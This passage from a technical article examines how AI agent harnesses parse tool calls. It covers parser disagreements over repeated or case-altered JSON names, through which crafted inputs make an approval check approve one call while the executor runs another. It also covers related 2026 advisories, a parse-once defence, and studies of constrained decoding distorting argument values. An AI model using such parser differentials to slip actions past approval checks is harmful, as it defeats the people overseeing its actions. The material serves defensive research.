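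The same standard applies the robustness principle to JSON as a whole by letting programs that read JSON be lenient while requiring programs that write it to follow the grammar strictly.

The other JSON standard, from TC39, doesn't require unique names. *duplicate names in json* quotes its wording, which leaves the matter to the software that processes JSON or to specifications for particular uses. TC39 also lets software impose its own restrictions, so a parser that rejects repeated names complies with that standard. Whether such a parser complies with Bray's standard is less clear, because that standard requires parsers to accept every valid text but also mentions parsers that reject repeated names and doesn't call them wrong.

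Douglas Crockford, who designed JSON, wanted a firmer rule. During a debate on an Erlang mailing list, O'Keefe (2011) asked Crockford about the sentence, and Crockford replied that it "SHOULD have said MUST". In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) considered that change impossible and suggested a compromise in which parsers should reject repeated names, and any parser that accepted them would have to keep the last one.

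Even an expert like Bray learned only in 2013 that repeated names were legal, and responded in *JSON Lesson* (2013) with "But please don't." Bray's 2017 standard warns about the consequences but doesn't include Crockford's compromise. In October 2025, a reader reported a sentence in that standard as an error because it seemed to contradict TC39's standard. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) shows that the report was rejected a day later.

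### What real parsers do

The programmer Nicolas Seriot wrote more than 300 small test files and gave them to over 30 JSON parsers. Seriot (2016) found no two parsers that accepted and rejected the same files. A separate look at the data they produced showed three treatments of a repeated name:

| What the parser returned for `{"a":1,"a":2}` | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only the last value, 2 | The tested parsers for Python, JavaScript, Go, Ruby and Rust |
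| Only the first value, 1 | Apple's parsers for Objective-C and Swift |
| Both values | cJSON (a parser for C), the R parsers |

Seriot also found that a checking program offered on the official JSON website wrongly accepted `1.`, a number with nothing after the decimal point. Seven other parsers also accepted it, and Seriot suspected that some of their developers had used the checker as a reference. That would be a small example of the process that Thomson and Schinazi describe. The checker's author has since fixed the error.

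The survey is ten years old and includes many parsers for Apple devices, so it is weak evidence of how any particular parser behaves today. But the standards still permit all three treatments of repeated names, and current agent software contains parsers that differ in the same way.

### Parsers in agent software

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared 12 parser configurations, 11 of them from software in real use. The configurations included general JSON parsers, parsers from agent frameworks, and two of the official MCP toolkits. The researchers gave each parser the same bytes, recorded the call it produced or its rejection of the input, and compared the results for every pair of parsers.

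Of the 55 possible pairs among eleven parsers, 43 disagreed on at least one of 22 crafted inputs. The inputs contained an argument's name twice or in a slightly different form, and two parsers disagreed if both accepted the text but returned different values for that argument. The disagreements come from design choices about which copy of a repeated name to keep and which spellings to treat as the same name.

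The programming language did not reliably predict whether two parsers would agree. Two parsers written in Go disagreed on some inputs, while the two MCP toolkits agreed on all 22. Even a single parser can be inconsistent. When a call in Python notation contained the same argument twice, vLLM's parser returned one result if it read the whole reply at once and a different one, a value that appeared nowhere in the call, if the reply arrived in pieces.

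The two MCP toolkits differed on types. Of the 22 type inputs that at least one toolkit accepted, 21 got through only one. Twenty of those were integers too large for 64 bits, and the other was a number in quotation marks, so the figure reflects two differences in policy, one of them tested 20 times. When only one toolkit accepts a call, the result will often be an error, which is less dangerous than both toolkits accepting the call but reading it differently.

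No two parsers disagreed on benign inputs. The figure of 43 is therefore the number of pairs that can disagree, and it doesn't predict how often they will disagree on ordinary calls.

Models seem unlikely to write repeated names by accident. The researchers asked models for exact copies of documents that contained repeated names. In the 195 trials where a repeated name could have survived in the raw text, no model repeated a name in the call itself. Ordinary calls can still lead to different actions for other reasons, such as the default values discussed earlier.

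Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also showed that when parsers disagree, an approval check can approve one call while the executor runs another. Before publication, they reported the problem privately to the developers of the affected products, and they withheld the names of products whose reports were still open.

### Three advisories from 2026

Developers had corrected several such problems earlier in the year, the first in the official MCP toolkit for Go. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, published in February, explains that the toolkit used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores letter case when it matches names to expected fields. But the protocol beneath MCP treats names as case-sensitive. Version 1.3.1 of the toolkit switched to a case-sensitive parser.

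According to OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (March 2026), the replacement also had a fault, which made it treat some names as identical to an expected name when they weren't. The parsing library's developers fixed this, and version 1.4.1 of the toolkit uses the fixed library.

The third advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026), appeared in May and concerns Envoy AI Gateway, which sits between agents and tool servers. The gateway also ignored letter case, partly because it relied on the Go toolkit. It rebuilds messages before forwarding them, so its reading could replace the one a stricter program had checked earlier. Version 0.6.0 fixed this.

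All three advisories describe what could have happened and mention no actual attack. Their ratings range from 8.2 out of 10 for the second to 3.7 for the third.

The two fixes to the Go toolkit show why correcting one parser at a time is slow. A fix that makes two components agree can make them disagree with a third. With *n* parsers on a path, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs have to agree, so a call that passes through five parsers depends on ten pairs. Updating any parser can break an agreement. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found three more products in which the component that checked a call and the one that acted on it treated letter case differently.

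### Parsing each call once

The alternative is to have only one reading. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a design in which the approval check and the executor use the same parsed object:

1. The harness waits until the call is complete and parses it once. If an argument contains JSON text inside a string, the harness parses that text too.
2. It keeps only the fields of the approved schema, including inside nested objects, and fills in the schema's default values.
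3. The approval check examines the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that object and never returns to the original text.

It no longer matters which copy of a repeated name the parser keeps, because the check runs on the same copy that the executor uses.

The second step prevents a less obvious problem. Suppose the first parser treats a field name as unknown, but a later component treats it as another spelling of a known field. An approval check may ignore the field as irrelevant, and the later component may then use its value. If the harness removes the field before the check, no later component can use it.

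When a person does the approval check, the approval prompt should show this final object. Showing the raw text wouldn't help much, because a repeated name is easy to overlook in a long call. The log should also record what the executor received. In most harnesses this is easy once the check and the executor share an object, because only one version of the call exists.

The rule also means that repair and coercion have to happen before the approval check. If a repair layer turns a truncated path into "/data/build", a person who sees the repaired call can at least notice that the folder is wrong. If the executor repairs the path after approval, it runs a different call from the one the person approved.

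#### A shared reading can still be wrong

Parsing once makes the components agree with each other, but it doesn't make them agree with the model. In the earlier constructed call to delete_files with the misspelled dryRun, the approval check and the executor would both receive:

```json
{"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 30, "dry_run": false}
```

The two components agree on how to read the call, and the tool still deletes the files that the model wanted to list. The design helps if a person reviews the call, because they see that dry_run is false, but an automatic check that permits deletions in this folder would let the call through.

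The agent is also not told about the lost field, so the approved schema still needs to forbid undeclared fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also recommend this, and found that it stopped some of their attacks even without the shared object.

### Why validation alone does not suffice

Validating a call's arguments before the tool runs does not guarantee that the tool receives the same arguments. The validator checks the data its own parser produced, and the executor may get different data if it parses the original text again. Both readings may even fit the schema. If a name appears twice with a different integer each time, one parser may use the first integer and the other the second, and most schemas have no rule that would exclude either.

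Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this with 7,412 crafted inputs. The table shows how many of them ran an action that the approval check had not approved, for one pair of parsers:

| Protection | Unapproved actions |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Validation against the schema | 352 |
| The check parses once but forwards the original text | 361 |
| The check and the executor share one parsed object | 0 |

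Most of the inputs were harmless even without protection, because a disagreement matters only if it affects something the check looks at. But validation stopped only nine of the 361 inputs that did matter. The third row shows why, since there the approval check parsed the call only once, but the executor parsed it again, and this was no better than no protection.

The shared object let nothing through on any of the six pairs of parsers tested. It also accepted all 1,120 ordinary calls collected from commercial models. In 200 of those, it filled in a default that the model had omitted.

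Another idea is to parse the text with two different parsers and reject the call if the results differ. This stopped some of the inputs and missed others, depending on which two parsers the researchers chose. If both parsers differ from the executor in the same way, the comparison finds no difference. It also can't help a check that searches the raw text for forbidden words, because that check doesn't parse the call.

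A provider's strict mode doesn't replace the design either. It controls the text the model generates, but not how later components read that text or whether one of them rewrites it.

The case for strict parsing is stronger. A harness can refuse any call that contains a repeated name, or two names that differ only in letter case. Version 2 of Go's JSON parser rejects repeated names and matches names exactly by default. With an option that also refuses unknown fields, it rejected all 22 inputs with repeated or altered names. These checks probably cause little disruption, since ordinary calls rarely contain such names.

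It also fits Thomson and Schinazi's advice to report a fault to whoever made it. This is easy in an agent, because the harness can send the error straight to the model. But a person who opens a faulty web page usually can't fix it, which is a good reason for browsers to be lenient.

But strict parsing covers only the ambiguities its developers thought of. It doesn't prevent a later component from changing a value's type or filling in a different default. With a shared object, the check runs on the result of those changes, so Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend using both.

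### When the tool runs somewhere else

If the approval check and the tool run in the same program, the harness can easily pass the same parsed arguments to the check and then to the tool's function.

Many tools run on a separate server, however, and an object has to become text again to cross a network. The server then parses that text, and its parser could read the call differently. To prevent this, the harness writes out the approved object after the check in a canonical form, with one fixed way to write each value, so that the server's parser can read it only one way. Every name appears once, strings contain only the escapes that JSON requires, and numbers stay within a range that every component reads the same way.

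The harness also attaches a cryptographic seal, computed with a secret key it shares with the executor. The executor verifies the seal before parsing anything, so it can detect changes made in transit. The seal covers the call's identifier too, because a model's reply can contain several calls, and a component that matches decisions to calls by order may mix up two calls that another component distinguishes by identifier.

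The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to see whether each was necessary. When undeclared fields were no longer stripped, 48 of the 7,412 inputs got through on one of the parsers. Up to 148 got through when the inputs were inside a string that the harness didn't parse. Without the seal, text inserted after the check changed the action on five of the six executors.

Anyone who holds the key can still forge a seal, and the executor has to keep a record of used calls to refuse an exact copy of an earlier one. The researchers' version doesn't check types, so it still needs a validator, and it can't handle schemas that offer alternative sets of fields. The operator also has to mark which arguments contain JSON text, because none of the surveyed tool schemas marked them.

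The system's designers ran the tests themselves, on inputs they generated. They have released most of their test software, so others can try to break the design. No one has yet reported how it performs in a deployed agent.

Deployment would be hardest for third-party tools, because a harness developer can share an object with the harness's own approval check but can't make an outside server verify seals or refuse ambiguous text. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore want MCP to require that every set of arguments have a single valid reading, that repeated names be rejected, and that schemas mark the arguments that contain JSON text. Until servers follow such a rule, a harness can reduce the risk by sending them the canonical form of the approved call instead of the model's original text.

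## What does constrained decoding guarantee?

Repair, coercion and validation all deal with a tool call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding works while the model is writing the call, by blocking tokens that would break the required format. If the software enforces every rule in the schema, a finished call will have the right form. Its values can still be wrong, and generation can still stop before the call is complete.

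### From a schema to a mask

The software that enforces the format, called an engine, first translates the schema into rules that it can check one token at a time. Some engines, such as Outlines, use a finite automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines an automaton by its states, its tokens, the moves between states that each token allows, an initial state and one or more accept states. A text is valid if its tokens lead from the initial state to an accept state. XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, which can also describe objects nested to any depth.

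Take a constructed tool whose only argument is the boolean dry_run. Slightly simplified, its automaton has six states:

| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | `{` |
| 1 | `{` | `"dry_run"` |
| 2 | `{"dry_run"` | `:` |
| 3 | `{"dry_run":` | `true` or `false` |
| 4 | `{"dry_run": true` | `}` |
| 5 | `{"dry_run": true}` | The end of the output |

State 5 is the accept state. The token that ends the output is available only there, so the model can't stop halfway through the object. A real engine is more complicated because tokens don't line up with JSON's punctuation. One token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a space, and the engine has to determine which tokens in the model's whole vocabulary fit the current state.

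Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that runs during generation:

1. The engine updates its state to match the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks every token as allowed or blocked.
3. The model computes its scores for the next token.
4. The mask removes the blocked tokens, and the software rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.
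5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens. If it is the end token, generation stops. Otherwise the software adds it to the text and the loop starts again.

According to AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, vLLM uses the same mechanism for tool calls, by converting the tools' schemas into constraints.

Constrained decoding prevents the misspelling that turned a preview into a deletion in an earlier example. Once the model has written `"dry`, the grammar allows `_run` and blocks `Run`, so the model can't produce the name `dryRun`.

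Masking doesn't necessarily slow generation down. If only one token is allowed, an engine can insert it without running the model. In tests with function-call schemas, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. llama.cpp's engine and Outlines took about 30, and Outlines also took 3.5 seconds to translate the schema.

The loop depends on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so tokens that are each valid can combine into invalid text. In an example from Dang and Ermon, both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but a model that takes its first character from ".1" and its second from "1." writes "..". Their method applies the automaton to all the positions together.

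### Feasible mass

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability the model gives to token *a*, and let *A* be the set of allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the probability after masking as:

*q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) / *α* if *a* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

Here *α* is the sum of *p*(*b*) over all tokens *b* in *A*. The paper calls it the feasible mass, the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens before the mask.

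In a constructed example, a user asks for something that neither of an agent's two tools can do. The model assigns a probability of 0.70 to declining in prose, but the grammar allows only tool names. For simplicity, each option is a single token.

| Option | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in prose | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| delete_files | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
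| list_files | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |

The feasible mass is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the grammar has removed 70% of the model's probability. The agent now calls delete_files two times out of three, although the model assigned it a probability of only 0.20. If the software always picks the most likely allowed token, the agent calls delete_files every time.

The 0.67 describes only how the model's probability is split between the two tools once it has to pick one. It doesn't mean the model considered a deletion appropriate. The call doesn't include the 0.30, so the harness can't distinguish it from a call the model was almost certain to make.

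Reddy and colleagues quantify the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single token, it equals log(1/*α*). With natural logarithms, this is 1.20 in the example, 0.01 when the feasible mass is 0.99, and zero when the grammar blocks nothing the model would have written.

Rescaling is the smallest change that obeys the grammar at that step. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* gives a short proof.

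 For any distribution *r* that uses only allowed tokens, the 2026 paper shows that:

KL(*r*, *p*) = KL(*r*, *q*) + log(1/*α*)

The second term doesn't depend on *r*, and the first is zero only when *r* equals *q*. So *q* is the distribution over the allowed tokens closest to the model's own.

### Why small changes can add up to a wrong value

Making the smallest change at every token doesn't produce the smallest change to the whole call. Constrained decoding can turn an age limit of "2 weeks" into the number 2, as AtomCode's repair did in an earlier example. In a constructed version of that example, the model is about to write the value of older_than_days, which must be an integer. It starts with 2 with probability 0.8 and 14 with probability 0.2. After 2, it continues with "weeks" with probability 0.95 and closes the object with probability 0.05. After 14, it always closes the object.

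| Text | Model's own probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks} | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0 |
| 2} | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 14} | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model gave 14 five times the probability of 2, the only other valid text. Masking makes 2 four times as likely as 14, because the mask allows 2 as the start of a valid number and blocks "weeks" only after the 2 is already part of the call.

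According to Reddy and colleagues, masking generally divides the probability of each valid text by the product of the feasible masses along its path. For "2}", this gives a probability of 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. Texts that pass through steps with a low feasible mass gain the most proportionally, even though the model was unlikely to write them.

The tool deletes everything more than two days old in both cases, but only AtomCode's repair is a silent change. With constrained decoding, the model emits a call containing the number 2, so the result is a generation error under Yang and colleagues' definition, and comparing the call with the executed action would not reveal it.

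Reddy and colleagues also give an example from a real model, which they asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and to answer in a JSON object with a single field. Under constrained decoding it answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. The feasible mass was close to zero for the first few tokens, because the model would normally have started with prose. The model answered 14 when it first wrote a draft without constraints and the software added that draft to the prompt for the constrained step. The draft leaves the grammar unchanged but makes the allowed tokens more likely.

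### What the providers' strict modes enforce

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes two levels of constraint. JSON mode, which is always on for tool calls, produces valid JSON but doesn't make it match a schema. Strict mode also makes it match the schema. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. In its example, a booking tool expects a whole number of passengers. Claude might write the string "two" or "2" without strict mode, but writes the number 2 with it.

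The providers support different parts of JSON Schema. Google's *Structured outputs* covers formatted replies, but Google also recommends the feature for generating tool inputs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fields | The schema must forbid them | The schema must forbid them | The schema can allow or forbid them |
| Optional fields | None, but a field can accept null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
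| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Schemas outside the limits | Error | Error | Google may reject very large or deeply nested ones |

OpenAI's strict mode allows only required fields, so all the strict-mode calls in the experiment by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz were complete. Anthropic permits optional fields, but each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* therefore suggests making an argument required if it has a sensible default, and having Claude write the value. The value then also appears in the call, where an approval check can examine it.

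A request to Anthropic can include at most 20 strict tools. For agents with more tools than that, Anthropic recommends reserving strict mode for the tools where a violation would cause real problems. An agent may therefore have both strict and ordinary tools.

A developer who gets an error for an unsupported keyword knows that the rule won't apply. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by rewriting the schema. If a field has a minimum of 100, the helper moves the minimum into the field's description, where the model can read it but the mask doesn't enforce it. Some helpers check the finished reply against the original schema, but the TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas does not. These helpers are for formatted replies, but a developer who rewrote a tool's schema in the same way would lose the same protection.

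### Exceptions to the guarantee

Token limits are the most important exception. The mask stops the model from ending a call early, but the provider can still cut the output off. A strict call that breaks off after `{"path": "/data/build` has followed the grammar up to that point.

In a sense, strict mode makes a repair layer more dangerous, because it prevents trailing commas, unescaped quotation marks and most of the other faults that the layer can fix safely. When a strict call still doesn't parse, the most likely cause is truncation, and any repair of a truncated call is a guess. OpenAI and Anthropic both mark truncated responses, and Anthropic advises retrying with a higher token limit. Google advises developers in its function-calling guide to check why generation stopped, in case the model failed to produce a valid call.

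A model can also reach the limit without making progress. JSON allows whitespace between its parts, so a mask normally allows it too. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model whose prompt doesn't ask for JSON "may generate an unending stream of whitespace". Every token in that stream is valid. vLLM has an option to block whitespace in constrained output.

Refusals are another exception. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has a success status code, so a harness has to check the stop reason to detect the refusal. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field.

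The third exception is that Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values chosen from a list of permitted values, even in strict tool calls. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may write "Conversation Topic 3", with no error and no special stop reason. Suppose a clean-up tool accepts the scopes "This folder" and "All folders", and its code treats anything other than "This folder" as "All folders". If Claude writes "This Folder", the tool cleans every folder. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values.

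Strict mode also doesn't affect software that handles the call later, such as the wrappers and shells in the study by Yang and colleagues.

### How much of a schema does an engine enforce?

Geng and colleagues compared six engines using 9,558 schemas from real projects, leaving out the very simplest and largest in their experiments. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Declared coverage: the engine accepts the schema without an error.
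- Empirical coverage: the output in the test fits the schema.
- True coverage: the engine allows every valid output and blocks every invalid one.

Testing can't establish true coverage, because most schemas have infinitely many possible outputs. The table shows the other two kinds of coverage for schemas for functions that models can call, and for medium-sized schemas from GitHub with 30 to 100 fields.

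| Engine | Functions: accepted | Functions: valid output | GitHub: accepted | GitHub: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

OpenAI and Gemini rejected many schemas, but their output was almost always valid for the ones they accepted. XGrammar accepted every function schema, but 7% of them did not lead to valid output. Some failures had causes other than a missing rule. Outlines, for example, often exceeded the 40-second time limit.

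The researchers generated only one output per schema, so a schema could count as covered because the model happened to follow a rule that the engine ignored. The official JSON Schema Test Suite is a better test of whether an engine enforces the rules, because it supplies both valid and invalid data for each feature. The next table counts the feature categories, out of 45, in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

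| Engine | Rejected the schema | Blocked valid data | Allowed invalid data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it often let invalid data through. Suppose a developer adds a minimum of 7 to older_than_days so that the agent can't delete recent files. An engine that rejects the schema alerts the developer, but one that ignores the minimum lets the model write 3, and the tool then deletes files from the past week unless something validates the finished call first.

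Blocking valid data can also change an action. If an engine's grammar for numbers left out the minus sign, a model that needed to set a freezer to −18 degrees could not write that value and might write 18 instead. This example is also hypothetical, and the benchmark doesn't report how often such errors lead to a wrong value.

The comparison dates from January 2025, and the researchers released it through Guidance's own project, so they had an interest in Guidance's strong results. The commercial figures are out of date. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for more of JSON Schema, and Anthropic's strict mode was not tested. Nobody appears to have published a newer comparison of this size.

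A tool's developer may not know which engine is in use. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* lists XGrammar and Guidance as its engines. In version 0.11.0, the default setting in the code picked an engine automatically for each request, with a warning that the choice could change in every release. It could also switch engines after an error. An upgrade could therefore change which rules the server enforced even if the tool's schema stayed the same.

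### Leaving room to decline

A schema for arguments restricts the form of the model's answer, but a list of tool names restricts which answers it can give, as Lee (2026) points out in *Repair, Not Improvement*. If the list contains only tools, the model cannot decline to call one. Lee therefore gave the model ten tool names plus "None" in experiments on whether models decline when they should.

Adding "None" to the grammar may not be enough. In the example with delete_files and list_files, the model put 0.70 on declining in prose, perhaps starting with "Sorry". If the grammar allows "None" but still blocks prose, and the model gave "None" almost no probability, the feasible mass stays near 0.30 and the agent still calls a tool. The prompt has to mention the option, as Lee's did.

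Another solution is to allow prose. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* has a mode that forces a tool call and a default mode in which the model can return either a call or prose. A third mode, Validated, constrains the output to one or the other. Forcing a call makes sense when the harness has determined that some tool applies. Otherwise, forcing a call creates the situation in the example.

A grammar can also prevent tool calls by accident. Lee describes a study in which a JSON Schema for the final answer stopped open-weight models from calling tools because it blocked the bracket that opens a call. Anthropic avoids this by applying the grammar for a formatted reply only to the reply.

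### Leaving a value unknown

Required arguments create the same problem on a smaller scale. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old logs" and the schema requires an integer for the age, the model has to write some number if it makes the call. OpenAI warns that models try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values as a result. It suggests telling the model what to return in such cases.

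The schema also needs a place for that answer. OpenAI's method is to let a required field accept null. A strict version of delete_files could look like this (constructed):

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "older_than_days": {
        "type": ["integer", "null"],
        "description": "Minimum age in days. Use 0 for all files, or null if the user gave no age."
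      },
      "dry_run": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "older_than_days", "dry_run"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The software behind the tool has to give null the same meaning as the tool's description. If the server still uses an older schema that accepts only integers, Ajv's type coercion would turn the null into 0, as in the earlier example, and the tool would delete files of any age. To prevent this, when the age is null, the tool should delete nothing and return an error that a number is required, so that the agent can check with the user.

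## Can a call that fits its schema still be wrong?

A schema for a calendar tool can require a meeting's length to be a whole number of minutes, but it doesn't contain the length the user asked for, so a call that books 180 minutes instead of 30 passes validation.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested whether enforcing a schema makes calls more accurate. Enforcing it nearly halved the share of correct calls for the small model in the test.

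### The 180-minute meeting

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Ray gave it 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each specifying the person, topic, date, time and length.

One mode relied on a prompt instruction to return JSON, without enforcement. The other used constrained decoding to enforce a schema that fixed date and time patterns and required a duration of at least one minute. A program then compared each call's date, start time, duration, attendee and topic with the request.

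| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration is wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic is wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several arguments are wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one failure, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model's call had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180. A calendar program would book the meeting and report success.

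No harness altered this call, so the 180 is a generation error by Yang and colleagues' definition. But the same model usually got the duration right when nothing enforced the schema, so a developer who blamed only the model would overlook the effect of schema enforcement.

### Did the model or the constraint produce the wrong value?

A wrong value can come from the model itself, which would write the same value without a constraint, or from a constraint that blocks what the model would otherwise have written. Running each request with and without the constraint helps to separate the two causes. In the calendar test, the number of correct calls fell from 183 without the constraint to 96 with it, so at least 87 requests that the model had handled correctly went wrong under the constraint.

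A parser can't detect either kind of error, because it receives only the finished call and 180 is a valid duration. A program would need the user's request to tell that the value is wrong, and it would need the probabilities that the mask removed, or a second run without the mask, to tell that the constraint caused the error. A maximum of 120 minutes in the schema would have ruled out this call, but not one that booked 60 minutes instead of 30.

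It isn't obvious how enforcing the schema could have led to 180, since the schema allows 30. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is never more than 1, so the probability of the correct text can't fall.

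All 200 unconstrained calendar calls already fitted the schema. A mask that allowed every valid way of writing a call would have blocked almost nothing, so the two modes should have given nearly the same results. Something else must have differed. The engine may have allowed only one argument order or spacing style, which would have forced the model away from its usual text. The prompts may also have differed. The template Ray prints doesn't list the argument names, yet the model got them all right without enforcement, so the template is probably incomplete. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

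Grammars that leave out valid text can do harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a complete grammar improved the output of a 2B and a 32B model and made no difference to an 80B model, but incomplete grammars reduced the share of working code by up to 97%. An even clearer case is the final-answer schema in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), discussed in the previous section, which stopped models from calling tools.

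### Malformed calls become valid wrong calls

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues concerns accuracy, so it treats a malformed answer and a valid wrong answer as equally bad. For an agent, the valid wrong answer is worse, because a harness can reject a malformed call but runs a valid one even if it's wrong.

In the constructed "2 weeks" example from the previous section, masking leaves the probability of the correct value, 14, at 20%, which is consistent with the proof. But if the harness rejects malformed calls, masking raises from 4% to 80% the chance that the tool deletes files it should have kept.

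Ray found a similar shift in a larger experiment with three models of 0.5B to 1.7B parameters. Each model answered 1,000 short problems, such as sums and logic puzzles, and the enforced schema allowed only the answer. Enforcement barely changed the share of replies that were both valid and correct, which went from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A dashboard that tracked only validity would have shown an improvement from 61.5% to 100%.

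Some of the malformed replies contained the right answer. Even if we count those as correct, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Accuracy also fell for a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 39.0% to 23.7% on the same kind of problem.

One of the three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate when the schema was enforced. Its unconstrained JSON was often malformed, and enforcement raised the share of valid replies by 53 points. But the share of replies that were valid but wrong also rose, by 37 points. Accuracy also depended on which program served the model, so part of the gain came from the software.

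### The debate over format and accuracy

Tam and colleagues started this debate in 2024 by reporting that models reason less accurately when they have to use a fixed format. Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models of 3B to 32B parameters on math, science and logic questions. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format requested by the prompt, and in a format also enforced by the decoder. Requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. The effect was significant for 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these already showed it when the prompt only requested the format.

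In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a test of three models on school mathematics. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Only one of Verma's three models did much worse, and an average over several models would mostly hide a large drop in one of them. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32B parameters, using the same prompt and output format for constrained decoding and free generation, and constrained decoding did as well or better. All their methods let the model reason before it gave its final answer. A schema with room only for an answer prevents this, unless the model has already reasoned elsewhere.

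#### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

That suggests a remedy, which Ray summarises as "reason free, constrain late". This method corrected the algebra answer in the previous section. For the calendar request, the model would first write the meeting's date, time and length in prose, then generate the call with that text in its prompt.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this with two separate calls to the model. The two-call method was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. The two-call method uses about twice as many tokens, which matters for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

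Ray's evidence for the remedy is weaker. In a study of four small models, formatting afterwards gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% for an enforced schema with only an answer field and 36.5% for one that also had a field for the model's reasoning. The study used only 20 examples for each type of task. The calendar test also includes a "delayed packaging" result of 91.5%, but there a program rewrote the unconstrained calls, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the model did the formatting itself.

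### Declining to call a tool

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can rule out some answers entirely. *Repair, Not Improvement*, by a different Lee, studies function calling. It tested three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none could. For the second group, the correct answer was "None", which both the prompt and the grammar allowed.

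Each model answered every request under three conditions, always with the same prompt:

- Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- Stopped: generation ended at the first line break.
- Constrained: the model had one line, and a grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

The middle condition is necessary because a grammar both restricts which tokens the model can write and determines where the answer ends. If Lee had compared only free and constrained answers, the effect of cutting the answer short would have looked like an effect of restricting the tokens.

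The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns compare constrained with free answers.

| Model and language of the request | Declining: stop rule | Declining: grammar added | Declining: total | Choosing a tool: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
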